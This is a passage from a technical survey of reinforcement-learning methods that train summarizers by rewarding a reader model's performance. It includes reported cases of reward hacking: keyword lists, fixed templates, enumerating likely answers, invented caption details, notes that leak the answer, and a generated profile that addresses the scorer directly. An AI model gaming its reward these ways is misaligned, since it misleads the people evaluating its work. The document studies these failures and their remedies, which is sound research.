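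$$\log\frac{p(x \mid x_{mask}, y)}{p(x \mid x_{mask})} > \tau\,\frac{|y|}{|x|}$$

The threshold, set by $\tau$, rises with the ratio of summary length to document length, so a longer summary has to help more. A reverse test blanks words in the summary and checks whether the document helps restore them, which filters out invented content. A third test limits the summary's length.

The summarizer Jung and colleagues trained on the selected pairs scored 42.0 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 37.7 for the Summary Loop. It also used a larger model and 4.5 million generated pairs, so the tests explain only part of the improvement. In another experiment, they sampled ten summaries per article and kept the one their tests ranked highest. People rated the chosen summaries above ChatGPT's. Choosing among ten summaries is closer to what a reward does, since it compares several summaries of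 one document.

A related measure is how much more probable a summary is given its own document than given others. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found that this quantity, per token of summary, tracked how well a second model could use the summaries (a correlation of −0.84 with that model's prediction error). They didn't train on it. With $N$ documents the estimate can't exceed $\log N$, and a summary reaches that limit when it clearly belongs to one document. If the measure were used as a reward, a summary might therefore score highly just by including a few distinctive names.

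Reinforcement learning on blanks returned in 2026, mainly to train models that keep notes on long texts. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrain*, join 150 Wikipedia passages into documents of 24,000 to 40,000 tokens and blank out one name, place or number throughout. The model reads the document in pieces, keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end names the missing item from the memory alone. In a further test, it uses its memory partway through to fill a blank in a piece it has already read. The reward for a complete run is

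$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{final answer correct}] + 0.5 \times \text{share of memory tests passed}$$

The second term rewards keeping details that the final answer doesn't need. In this method, the same model writes the memory and answers from it, whereas the Summary Loop uses a frozen reader. The model could therefore learn to take notes that only it reads well.

Li and colleagues then tested the models on questions that require several passages to answer, using documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. The table gives the average percentage scores.

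| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 56.2 | 45.4 |
| Questions only | 65.1 | 55.9 |
| Blanks, then questions | 70.3 | 73.5 |

Without training, the models scored 22.0 and 20.8, but they had to read each document all at once, so much of the trained models' gain may come from reading in pieces. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Training on blanks before questions added 5 and 18 points, although it also meant 300 more training steps. Blanks alone did worse than questions alone on both models, as expected, since the test consists of questions.

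*SUMONE* is the closest successor to the Summary Loop. Its reader, as described earlier, reconstructs the hidden blocks of an AI agent's record, each about 512 tokens long. A list of keywords should be much less useful here than for filling single blanks. If $r_i$ is the share of block $i$ that the reader recovers and $p_i$ the share of its reconstruction that is correct, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{max}}$$

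where $m$ is the number of hidden blocks, $|S|$ the length of the summary and $L_{max}$ its maximum length. The term $p_i$ checks the reconstruction, not the summary, so an invented claim costs reward only if it misleads the reader.

The paper includes a test of whether reconstruction is worth the trouble. Another copy of the small model had the same training data, amount of training and length penalty, but its reward was a language model's overall judgement of the summary.

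| Reward | Web search | Software repair | Past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Overall judgement | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The first two columns show how well an agent did its work using the summaries, and the last shows how well a model answered questions from them. Reconstruction did best in all three. The overall judgement did better than reconstruction on only one of the four kinds of question about past conversations, questions about facts that had changed (0.71 against 0.43).

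The length penalty still needs careful tuning. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.1, which subtracts at most 0.1 from a reward that can reach 2. Doubling $\lambda$ lowered the score on past conversations from 0.47 to 0.38, and reducing it to 0.01 produced needlessly long summaries.

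## What changes when the reader has to complete a task?

The readers in earlier sections answered questions about the source or restored its words. A task reward depends on how well the reader uses the summary to do something else, such as repairing a program, predicting how a student will answer or guessing which jobs a user will apply for. A fact is worth keeping if it helps the reader do the task better, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts a summary should keep.

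Much of this work is for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. Their records can grow longer than a model can read at once, so the summarizer reads them piece by piece. At each step, it uses its previous summary $z_{t-1}$ and the next piece of text $o_t$ to write a new summary $z_t$ of at most $K$ tokens, which replaces the old one. It cannot reread earlier pieces, so any fact it drops is lost unless later text repeats it. A separate frozen model then acts on the summary.

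### One reward for many updates

The reward often arrives only after the last of many updates, and it doesn't show which of them helped. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles this credit-assignment problem in the simplest way, by giving every update the same credit. Its model reads a document 5,000 tokens at a time, keeps a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and then answers a question from the memory. Unlike the summarizers discussed so far, it has the question while it reads, and it answers the question itself.

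The model makes several runs through each document. A run earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every update in the run gets the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. If one run in four succeeds, all its updates get +0.75 and all the updates in the other three get −0.25. If the successful run deleted a crucial name at the third update and happened to see it again at the ninth, training still makes the deletion more probable. The self-critical method has the same weakness because it gives every word in a summary the same credit, but here the chain is longer. A document of 60,000 tokens, the length used in training, takes 12 updates, and one of 3.5 million takes 700.

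The method still worked well on questions whose answers depend on a few passages scattered among irrelevant ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by document length in tokens.

| Model | 7,000 | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading directly | 52 | 33 | 2 | – |
| The same model with trained memory | 81 | 80 | 74 | 72 |

Reading in pieces without this training also beat direct reading, but accuracy still fell sharply as documents got longer. Yu and colleagues placed half of the needed passages at the start of the document and half at the end. The trained model's accuracy didn't fall, so it could keep a fact through dozens of updates. Knowing the question makes this much easier, since the model can ignore anything irrelevant to it.

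### A score after every update

The summarizer that Jeong and colleagues trained in *MaxIM* reads a scientific paper in chunks of about 500 tokens, up to 20 in training and 25 in the test. It keeps a summary of at most 500 tokens, so the final summary is about 4% as long as the text. The frozen reader then answers five multiple-choice questions that the summarizer never sees.

To guide the early updates, the researchers added a score after each one. They first trained a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critic, to predict which answers the reader would choose from a given summary. The critic trained on good, vague and deliberately falsified summaries of papers that were not used to train the summarizer. During the summarizer's training, the critic is given the questions and the correct answers. As described earlier, each new summary's score is the average log-likelihood of the correct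 answers minus its value with no summary. If a summary raises the probability of one correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75, that answer contributes log 3, or 1.10, which adds 0.22 to the average over five answers. If a later update deletes the relevant fact, the score drops at that update and stays low, while runs that kept the fact keep scoring well.

The credit for an update is a discounted sum of everything that follows it:

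$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} 0.9^{\,k-t}\,\big(R_k + 0.1\,\lambda\,\hat{r}_k\big)$$

$T$ is the number of updates and $R_k$ is the reader's exam result, which is zero until the last update. The term $\hat{r}_k$ combines the score above with the earlier check that the new summary follows from the old one and the new chunk. Both pass through S-shaped curves, with weights of 0.30 and 0.11. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 partway through training, so the critic's errors can't influence the final stage.

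With these settings, the exam result counts more for later updates, and the stepwise scores count less. For the first of 20 updates, the exam result can add at most 0.14 to the credit, while the stepwise scores can move it by up to 0.18 in either direction. For the last update, the exam result can add 1 and the stepwise scores about 0.02.

The researchers tested each version on 338 papers that they had not used in training. Each wrong answer lowers the score by a third of a point, and each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points.

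| Training | Exam score |
|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 31.3% |
| Imitating summaries written with the questions in view | 38.8% |
| Exam result only, equal credit (MemAgent's method) | 52.9% |
| Exam result only, discounted credit | 54.4% |
| Exam result and predictability of answers | 51.5% |
| Stepwise scores only | 50.3% |
| Full method | 66.4% |

The 52.9% comes from using MemAgent's credit rule in this loop, with the same Gemini model as the other rows, so it is weak evidence about MemAgent's own system.

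Rewarding the exam result alone brought most of the improvement over the untrained model. Adding a score for making the answers more predictable after every update lowered the outcome by 2.9 points, which may be chance. The 12-point gain appeared only when the reward also included the check on the summary's support. The schedule for $\lambda$ mattered too. Keeping the stepwise scores at full weight throughout gave 57.1%, and phasing them out earlier or later gave about 61%. On 44 validation papers, the best schedule led the others by only 1 to 3 points. The standard errors reflect differences between papers, not between repeated training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

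A separate test gives better evidence that the stepwise scores help with credit assignment. Jeong and colleagues wrote questions only about chunks 3 to 7, so the summarizer had to preserve the answers through 13 to 22 further updates. The full method scored 48.6%, compared with 32.2% for training on the exam result alone, 17.4% for the untrained model, and 12.5% for imitation.

### How the summarizer uses its space

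The advantage also holds at other token limits.

| Token limit | Untrained | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 34.3% |
| 300 | 22.4% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| 800 | 38.9% | 67.0% |
| 2,000 | 64.3% | – |

The trained summarizer scored slightly higher with 100 tokens than the untrained one did with 500, and slightly higher with 500 than the untrained one did with 2,000. Its score hardly rose between 500 and 800 tokens, so the length limit was probably no longer its main problem by then.

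Part of the explanation is how the summarizers treat new material once the summary is full. With a 500-token limit, the trained and untrained models both added about half of the claims in each of the first five chunks to the summary. In the last five, the untrained model added 15%, because it tended not to overwrite older text. Training on the exam result raised this to 20%, and the full method raised it to 27%.

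However, including more facts does not guarantee a higher exam score. The model trained only on stepwise scores averaged 63 claims that the paper supported, compared with 54 for the full method, but scored 16 points lower on the exam.

### Predicting a student's answers

A summary can also describe a person, and the reader's task is then to predict what that person will do. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, trained a model to read a student's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and write a short description of what the student knows. A frozen reader, Gemma 3 27B, sees only the description and predicts whether the student will get each of 20 other questions right. The reward is the share of correct predictions.

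The students were simulated, so the researchers could compare each description with the truth. Each student had mastered some of the four arithmetic operations and had systematic misconceptions, such as forgetting to carry in addition. With a perfect description, GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers correctly, so most of the difficulty is in writing the description. After training on 800 students, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters wrote more useful descriptions than GPT-4o did.

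The descriptions became more specific and more accurate about which operations a student had mastered. But the rate at which they identified misconceptions did not change significantly, even though identifying these is what makes a written description more useful to a teacher than a table of marks. The reward may explain this, because a student who fails every multiplication involving 9 might get only two of the 20 questions wrong for that reason, so spotting the misconception adds at most 0.10 to the reward. The researchers found that a further reward for naming misconceptions could make the model mention them explicitly.

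They also measured how the summary step affects accuracy by having models predict directly from the full record of answers. GPT-4o got 85% right directly and 80% from a description on the simulated students, and 66% either way on real ones. With a description, GPT-5 did equally well on the simulated students and 3 points worse on the real ones. The untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 63% to 79% on the simulated students when it wrote a description first. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so writing a description may have helped the weaker ones work out the pattern.

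### Predicting what a user will do

LinkedIn uses a similar reward for summaries of its members. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to condense about 5,000 tokens on a member (profile, career, searches and past applications) into a few sentences. A larger frozen model reads this summary and predicts whether the member applied for a given job. The site's logs record whether the member did, so nobody has to label the data.

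The researchers compared three rewards. One gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another asks the reader to rank five jobs and scores the ranking, with more weight on lists in which the member's responses varied. The third uses the reader's confidence:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) & \text{if the member applied} \\ \log p(\text{no}) - \log p(\text{yes}) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

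They limited this reward to values between −4 and 6.

The confidence reward produced the worst profiles. They concentrated on the member's recent activity and used little from the other sources. Arora and colleagues call this a selection effect. A few decisive features raise the reader's confidence a lot, while subtler facts barely affect it and so disappear from the profile. In one example, a system administrator's profile no longer mentioned Linux or Azure. It ended with the statement that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which instructs the scorer instead of describing the member.

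The formula itself encourages this. Suppose members with a certain history apply for 60% of jobs of a particular kind. An ordinary log-likelihood reward, such as the one in *MaxIM*, is highest on average when the reader gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Under the formula above, the average reward is 0.2 times the difference between the two logarithms, so it keeps rising as the reader becomes more certain. It is 0.08 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.8 at 0.98. The uneven limits add to the problem, because a near-certain prediction can earn 6 when right but lose only 4 when wrong. A summarizer can therefore raise its reward by making the reader overconfident. For this reason, the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Kwiatkowski and colleagues that log-probability rewards are dependable.

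GPT-o1 rated the profiles on three measures. The last column shows the AUC of LinkedIn's own engagement predictor when it used the profiles (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one).

| Reward | Supported claims | Sources reflected | Conciseness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% | 0.769 |
| Ranking | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% | 0.749 |
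| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% | – |

The selection effect barely shows in the second column, presumably because a source counts as reflected even if the profile includes only one detail from it.

The AUC was 0.743 with either the site's usual hand-made features or summaries from the untrained model. Using up to 750 tokens of the raw text gave an AUC of 0.747, still lower than with the trained profiles, which were about 150 tokens long. In a two-week test on live traffic, the trained profiles raised job applications by 1.2%.

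The researchers had to fix two other problems. Profiles grew rapidly without a length limit, so the researchers subtracted from the reward 0.00001 times the square of the number of tokens beyond 150, which is 0.1 for a profile of 250 tokens. The summarizer also added lists of jobs the member might like, sometimes without support in the data. Because these lists appeared in a separate paragraph, a penalty of 1 for writing more than one paragraph removed them.

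### Agents that summarize their own work

A coding agent's commands, program outputs and error messages can fill its context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, before it finishes a task. Usually, the agent then summarizes its record and continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this well. When space runs short, the agent writes a summary and continues with it and the last two steps, up to three times per task. The reward depends only on whether the finished code is correct. The researchers did not score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed score might miss details the agent later needs.

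The summaries divide a run into segments, and training handles each segment separately. If every segment ended with the final reward, training would treat an early summary as though the solution came right after it. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the credit in each segment by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of trained tokens that come later. $\gamma$ is 1, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the weight in *MaxIM*) is slightly below 1. If $\lambda$ is 1 − 1/15,000 and 15,000 trained tokens follow, the segment keeps 37% of its credit.

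The choice of summarizer affected how many tasks the same agent solved. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it solved 49.0% with the weakest of three summarizers and 55.5% with the strongest. Training a model as both agent and summarizer raised scores by 5 to 7 points for each of two models, on this test and on a test of command-line work. These gains come from both better coding and better summaries. The developers of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, used this method in its training.

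In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose when to summarize. It can open a separate branch for a subtask and, when finished, reduce the branch to a short note on the outcome. Their reward includes scores for dividing the work sensibly. The trained agent matched or beat agents that keep their full history in context, while using a tenth as much context.

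Poor summaries can also undermine an agent's training. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the available space. The agents continued with a fragment of their record and repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30. A penalty on long runs would have punished the repetition without restoring the missing information.

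Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, object to judging summaries by the final outcome at all. An agent may succeed despite a bad summary, because it never needed the missing part, or fail for reasons unrelated to the summary. They propose a local test. They restart the agent from the same point, sometimes with the original record and sometimes with the summary, and count how many of its next few actions fail or repeat earlier ones. If $G$ is that count, the summary's score is

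$$Q = -\big(\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{summary}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{record}}]\big)$$

Like the stepwise reward in *MaxIM*, this method scores each summary separately, but it measures what the agent does and doesn't need a list of questions. Min and colleagues used the scores to rewrite the summarizer's instructions, without training it.

Their experiments also found a fault that questions about facts would probably miss. Their agents operate simulated phone and shopping apps and can look up any fact again, but they lost track of their progress when working from a summary. In one test, the agent had finished its task and only needed to say so. It did so in 67% of trials with the full record, in 45% with a summary under a limit of 2,000 tokens, and in 77% when the researchers instead cut off the older part of the record at the same limit.

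In other cases, the summary omits part of the task. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) describes a calculation that should have covered only coworkers. The summary left out this restriction and directed the agent to answer 1,676. Three new summaries written with the same instructions led to the same wrong answer. After the researchers revised the instructions to require that summaries keep every condition of the task, the agent checked who the coworkers were and correctly answered 786 in all three trials.

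### Compressing search results

The problem is simpler for systems that look up documents before answering, because the question is already known when the compressor runs. *EffComp*, described earlier, rewards a model for selecting sentences from which a reader answers one question correctly.

*RECON* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the reader, a search agent that learns to use summaries from a fixed compressor. The compressor, which has 3 billion parameters, first learns to recognize relevant text and then to imitate a larger model's summaries. The method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 14.5% for a small agent and 3.0% for a larger one, and shortened the text they had to read by 35%. Without the compressor's relevance training, the larger agent's training collapsed. The compressor is never rewarded for the agent's answers, so these results don't show what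 training it on reader accuracy would add.

### One known task or a general reader?

A summarizer that knows the task needs much less space relative to the length of its source. MemAgent, which sees the question as it reads, needs 1,024 tokens to answer it after reading 3.5 million. *MaxIM*'s summarizer has to prepare for unknown questions. It uses 500 tokens for a paper of about 12,500, and its reader still finds too little information to answer about a third of the questions.

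A summarizer trained for one use may work badly for others. *SUMONE* learns by helping a general reader reconstruct an agent's record, while CoMem learned from the behaviour of the agent it serves. The two can be compared by how well the same agent did its work with each.

| What the agent reads | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Summaries by the untrained small model | 0.29 | 0.51 |
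| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| *SUMONE* | 0.48 | 0.59 |

CoMem nearly matched *SUMONE* on software but was little better than the untrained model on web searches. This fits the idea that training a summarizer on behaviour limits it to particular kinds of task. However, *SUMONE* was trained on records of both kinds of task, so some of its lead may come from its training data.

Specialized training doesn't always have this drawback. Yu and colleagues asked their question-trained models to summarize government reports and measured ROUGE-1 recall. The larger model improved from 31.2 to 37.2, while the smaller one fell from 30.9 to 30.3. On meeting transcripts, both gained about 2 to 3 points. Recall favours longer summaries, so this is modest evidence that the skill carries over.

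Even closely related tasks can favour different summaries. In the LinkedIn study, profiles trained on one job at a time helped the site's predictor more than profiles trained on rankings. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the predictor also learned from single jobs.

Developers can also keep the summarizer general and adapt the reader. *SUMONE* trained the reading agent further on each kind of task, with the summarizer in place, and raised its score from 0.48 to 0.55 on web searches and from 0.59 to 0.68 on software repair. Some of that gain must come from practice at the task. On web searches, an agent that received the same training but wrote its own summaries scored slightly higher, at 0.57, though each query cost about a third more.

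## Can a summary win by listing likely answers?

A reader sometimes needs only one word from a summary to answer a question. In the Varna bridge example, the reader could get the day of the closure right because the summary mentioned only one day. A summarizer could therefore earn part of a question-answering reward by copying the names, places, dates and similar items that questions are likely to ask for, without the statements that give them meaning.

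The earlier reference was "Inspectors found cracks, so the Varna bridge closed on Monday", and the new candidate is "Varna, Monday, cracks, inspectors". The table shows how two imaginary readers might answer. The guessing reader always returns the most plausible words in the summary, while the strict reader answers only if the summary states the fact.

| Question (expected answer) | Guessing reader | Strict reader |
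|---|---|---|
| When did it close? (Monday) | Monday | no answer |
| What did inspectors find? (cracks) | cracks | no answer |
| Why did it close? (inspectors found cracks) | cracks | no answer |
| Reward, exact wording required | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reward, token F1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Reward, lenient judge | 1.00 | 0 |

When answers must match the exact wording, the true paraphrase and the true sentence without the reason each scored 0.33, and the list scores twice as high as either if the reader guesses. The list would also score higher than the paraphrase on ROUGE-1 (0.57 against 0.30), because all four of the list's words occur in the reference. It scores zero on ROUGE-2.

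The "why" question exposed the sentence with the reversed cause, but it doesn't reliably expose the list. Cracks are a common reason for closing a bridge, so the reader can infer the connection from general knowledge, and a lenient judge may accept "cracks" as the reason.

The list also benefits from having only one item of each type. If every question asks for a name, the names compete with each other. Suppose the reference has $n$ names, each the answer to one question, and the summary lists $k$ of them plus $m$ others. A reader that picks at random earns on average

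$$\frac{k}{n}\times\frac{1}{k+m}$$

If the reference contains five names, a summary that lists one of them earns a reward of 0.20, and so does a summary that lists all five. Adding five more names from elsewhere in the article lowers the reward to 0.10. A longer list raises the reward only if the reader can match names to questions, for instance by distinguishing names of people from names of places.

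### Too many names distract the reader

Eyal and colleagues warn that simply adding names to a summary lowers the reader's accuracy, because the reader has more possible answers to choose from. They found that their reader restored fewer names from full articles than from the reference summaries. This evidence is indirect, because articles are also much longer and the study didn't test adding names to summaries.

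Their test with shuffled reference summaries comes closer to a list. The reader restored 30.9% of the names, far fewer than with the words in order. Picking at random among the six names in an average reference would restore about 17%. The reader probably did better than that partly because it could rule out other names in the cloze question, such as Arsenal and the EPL in "Arsenal beat ____ 1-0 in the EPL".

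The questions also replaced the remaining names with codes such as "@entity7", which hid from this reader whether a name belonged to a club or a player. A modern language model that sees the real names can probably answer more questions from a list.

The same researchers counted names to find out why summarizers scored badly on APES, their cloze metric. They call a name salient if it also appears in the reference.

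| Summaries | Names | Salient names | APES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing summarizer | 4.90 | 2.57 | 38.2 |
| Their own starting model | 4.99 | 2.61 | 39.8 |
| Human-written references | 6.00 | 4.90 | 85.5 |

Almost half of the names that the summarizers included were the wrong ones, so Eyal and colleagues trained their model to recognize the salient names in an article. An extra layer of the network estimates the probability that each source word belongs to a salient name. The training target is 1 for words in names that also appear in the reference summary and 0 for all other words. They add this layer's error to the usual imitation loss.

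At writing time, the program keeps several partial summaries, extends them word by word and prefers those with the best score. The new model subtracts a penalty from that score:

$$ep = \gamma\sum_i \max\Big(a^e_i - \sum_j a_{ij},\ 0\Big)$$

Here $a^e_i$ is the probability that source word $i$ belongs to a salient name, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of that source word when the model chooses summary word $j$. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5. If a word has a probability of 0.9 and receives a total attention of 0.3, it adds 0.3 to the penalty.

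The APES score rose from 39.8 to 46.1 and ROUGE-1 from 39.3 to 40.2. Giving the model the true positions of the salient names raised APES only to 46.3, so the layer was already good enough at finding them. The model did best on articles that repeat their salient names. Each salient name appeared 4.9 times on average in articles whose summaries scored perfectly, versus 3.6 times in articles whose summaries scored zero.

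In one example, about the football club Bolton, the APES score rose from 0.33 to 1.00. The new summary added that the manager had fined Barry Bannan and Neil Danns two weeks' wages, so it gave the names along with what had happened. But it also dropped Eidur Gudjohnsen from a sentence about two players who had joined on short-term deals, and no question covered that fact.

This is good evidence that a summarizer can raise its score by choosing better names without its summaries becoming lists. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because APES never served as a reward. Throughout training, the model learned from reference summaries written in full sentences.

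### Template sentences

A bare list reads badly, so a reward that includes fluency should discourage it, but a summarizer can still put keywords into a fluent template. This happened in the Summary Loop, which rewards fluency as well as restored words. Laban and colleagues report that at one point in training, the summarizer wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", with keywords from the article in the slots. These sentences are grammatical, and the keywords help the coverage model fill some blanks, so every article brings a small positive coverage score. The claim that X talked with Y was often false.

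To stop this, the researchers kept the last 100 summaries and counted the words at each position. If any word appeared at the same position in more than half of them, they subtracted 2 from the reward, a large penalty given that the trained summarizer's average reward was about 2.65. In their example, "talks" was the second word and "about" the fifth in most summaries.

The rule looks only at repeated words in fixed positions, which leaves several gaps:

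- A template that appears in 40% of summaries costs nothing, and a model could alternate between three templates without any penalty.
- Names of different lengths shift the words that follow. "Chile talks with Peru" has "talks" in second position, but "The president talks with Peru" has it in third.
- If the sampled and the greedy summary both follow the template, both lose 2 points and the penalty cancels in self-critical training. The penalty teaches the model something only when a sample departs from the template.

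The rule still worked well enough in practice, with only 2.5% of the finished model's summaries triggering it. But it doesn't check whether a summary is true, and about a quarter of the final summaries contradicted their articles.

### Cases with language-model readers

In the clearest recent case, *Thinking as Compression* (2026), a model reads a question and a long text, then writes short notes. A frozen language model answers from the notes alone, and the reward depends on whether its answer matches the expected one. The note-writing model could earn this reward by solving the question itself and writing down the answer. The researchers therefore gave zero reward to any notes that a rule flagged for such shortcuts, and they tested what happened without this penalty.

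| Training | Exact match | Share of text kept | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.8% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| No rule against shortcuts | 61.7% | 10.3% | 71.7% |
| No length reward | 58.3% | 36.2% | 2.0% |

Removing the rule raised accuracy by 10 points and left the notes about the same length, so it would have looked like an improvement on the usual measurements. The instructions also told the model not to state a final answer. If the researchers kept these instructions in the second run, the instructions had little effect against the reward.

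The flagged share under the full reward is probably too low. In a sample from the fully trained model, the question is which of two films came out earlier. The notes give both release years, 2004 and 1965, but also name the earlier film.

A correct answer is useful to someone who asked exactly that question. But it lets the reader succeed without any evidence from the source, so the reward no longer measures whether the summary provides that evidence. A summarizer that doesn't know the questions can't simply give the answer and would have to list several likely ones.

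Image captioning is a closer parallel, because the writer has to prepare for unknown questions. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a model to describe images and rewarded it when a language model that couldn't see the image correctly answered multiple-choice questions from the description. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, later compared this model with its base model and with their own model, trained on a mix of accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and language quality.

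| Captioning model | Question score | Preference score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Trained on questions | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| Trained on the mix | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

The preference score comes from comparing captions in pairs. Training on questions made captions three times as long and much better for answering questions, but lowered their preference score. The question-trained model's caption for a picture of a carved pumpkin is a numbered inventory with ten headings, and it breaks off before the end. It includes a scrap of paper with the number 4 on it and a paper hat or wig, neither of which a human description of the picture mentions.

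Most entries in an inventory like this describe the object as well as name it, but the inventory follows the same logic as a bare list of names, because each extra detail might answer a question and carries no penalty if it doesn't. The invented details are harder to attribute to the questions. For a picture of a statue, both the question-trained model and the model trained on the mix described a stone hand as wearing gloves.

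*MaskSearch* (2025) describes a model that answers questions after searching for information. One version of its reward was token recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The model added a lot of irrelevant text, which recall doesn't penalize. When the researchers penalized length, the answers became much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing possible answers. Using another model's judgement of the answer as the reward did better than recall alone by 34.7 points and better than recall with the length penalty by 19.5. This model wrote answers, not summaries, but a summary scored by a lenient reader could also gain reward by listing possible answers.

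Arora and colleagues give a similar explanation for why LinkedIn profiles kept getting longer under a confidence reward, which also narrowed their content. Longer text is more likely to contain words that raise the reward. Instructions to write shorter profiles slowed the growth but didn't stop it.

Not every content reward has this effect. Li and colleagues trained summarizers on topic coverage, then had two team members read 200 randomly chosen summaries. They found no excessive repetition of topic words, which they attribute partly to the length reward. However, a check for repetition would not detect a summary that lists many different topics.

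Other developers guard against gaming that they expect but don't report seeing. *Visionary-R1* (2025) trains a model to describe an image before reasoning about it, and a language model tries to answer the question from the description. The researchers feared that the trained model might put its reasoning and answer into the description, so they instructed the language model to filter these out. The bare Varna list is also only a prediction. None of the systems above produced one, though the template sentences came close.

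### How well the remedies work

A list leaves out who did what to whom, so it should fail on questions about relations, unless the reader can guess the relation. Any reader given "inspectors, cracks" knows that the inspectors found the cracks, but a reader given "Arsenal, Burnley" can't tell who won. Readers can guess causes too, as the "why" question about the bridge showed. The best test questions are therefore about relations that could plausibly have gone either way.

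**Plausible wrong options.** Some wrong options in Huang and colleagues' relational cloze questions are easy to reject without a summary, such as the one in which interest rates increase the Federal Reserve. The researchers tried to avoid weak options by keeping the three that made the most natural sentences according to a language model. But if a summary lists only the important names, the reader can also eliminate any option with a borrowed phrase that isn't on the list. Making the wrong options from names in the summary would prevent this, but the researchers would have to write new options for each candidate summary.

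Asking the reader to write longer answers removes the options. In *SUMONE*, for example, the reader must reconstruct whole blocks of text. A reader given only keywords has to guess how they connect, and wrong guesses lower the reward.

**A reader that requires support.** The strict reader in the table at the start of this section gives the list no credit, but a common instruction is weaker. *SafeCap* (2026), another captioning method, tells its reader to "Answer the question using only the description." The answer "Monday" satisfies this instruction because the word is in the list. To reject that answer, the reader would need to be allowed to refuse and told to check that the text connects the day with the closure.

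Negative marking reduces what the summarizer can gain from guesses. Jeong and colleagues deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, so random guessing among four options earns nothing on average. But a list that lets the reader rule out two of the four still earns a third of a point on average. A reader that is too strict might also reject a terse but clear summary such as "Varna bridge shut Monday: cracks".

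If a summarizer can't see the questions, it can't just write down the answers. Xing and colleagues also drew questions at random from a larger set for each image and shuffled the options every time, so that a preference for option A couldn't affect the reward. Their model still learned to write inventories. Varying the questions makes it harder to prepare for particular ones, but it also gives the summarizer more reason to mention everything. If only the wording varies and most questions still ask for names, the summarizer can learn that pattern too.

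A length limit discourages inventories because every irrelevant detail takes space from something useful. It is less effective against lists of likely answers, because a list is the most compact way to mention many names. Ten words are enough for the whole Varna reference or for ten separate names. This fits the result in *MaskSearch*, where enumeration persisted despite the length penalty.

Ye and colleagues gave captions credit for good writing only if they were between half and twice as long as the reference. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length increased the average length from 203 to 313 and the question score from 75.3 to 75.9, but lowered the preference score from −19.0 to −62.7. In a separate test, they removed the language-quality score, and the average length grew from 203 to 375. The question score again rose slightly while the preference score fell sharply.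 Judging by the question score alone, the researchers would have chosen the worse captions both times.

*EffComp* makes a list of names impossible because its model can only keep or drop complete sentences from the source, so each name stays in its original sentence. The model can still keep a sentence that mentions the answer without supporting it, and the method can't be used with a summarizer that writes its own text.

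## Why can disjointed fragments score well?

A reader often needs only a phrase to answer a question. Unlike *EffComp*, a summarizer that can cut inside a sentence, or that writes its own text, can keep the phrase and drop the words around it. Suppose it reduces "Inspectors found cracks, so the Varna bridge closed on Monday" to "cracks found, Varna bridge closed, inspectors, Monday". This is more than a list of names, because both verbs are there. But the fragments fit several stories:

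| Story | Who found the cracks | What came first | Why the bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks, so the bridge closed on Monday | Inspectors | The discovery | The cracks |
| The bridge closed on Monday for painting, and inspectors then found cracks | Inspectors | The closure | Painting |
| A cyclist found cracks, and inspectors closed the bridge on Monday | A cyclist | The discovery | The cracks |

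Most readers will assume the first story because it is the most common kind. Including the word "so" therefore increases the reward only when the reader would otherwise have guessed wrong. If 90% of such reports follow the usual pattern, stating the cause raises accuracy on the "why" question by at most 10 points.

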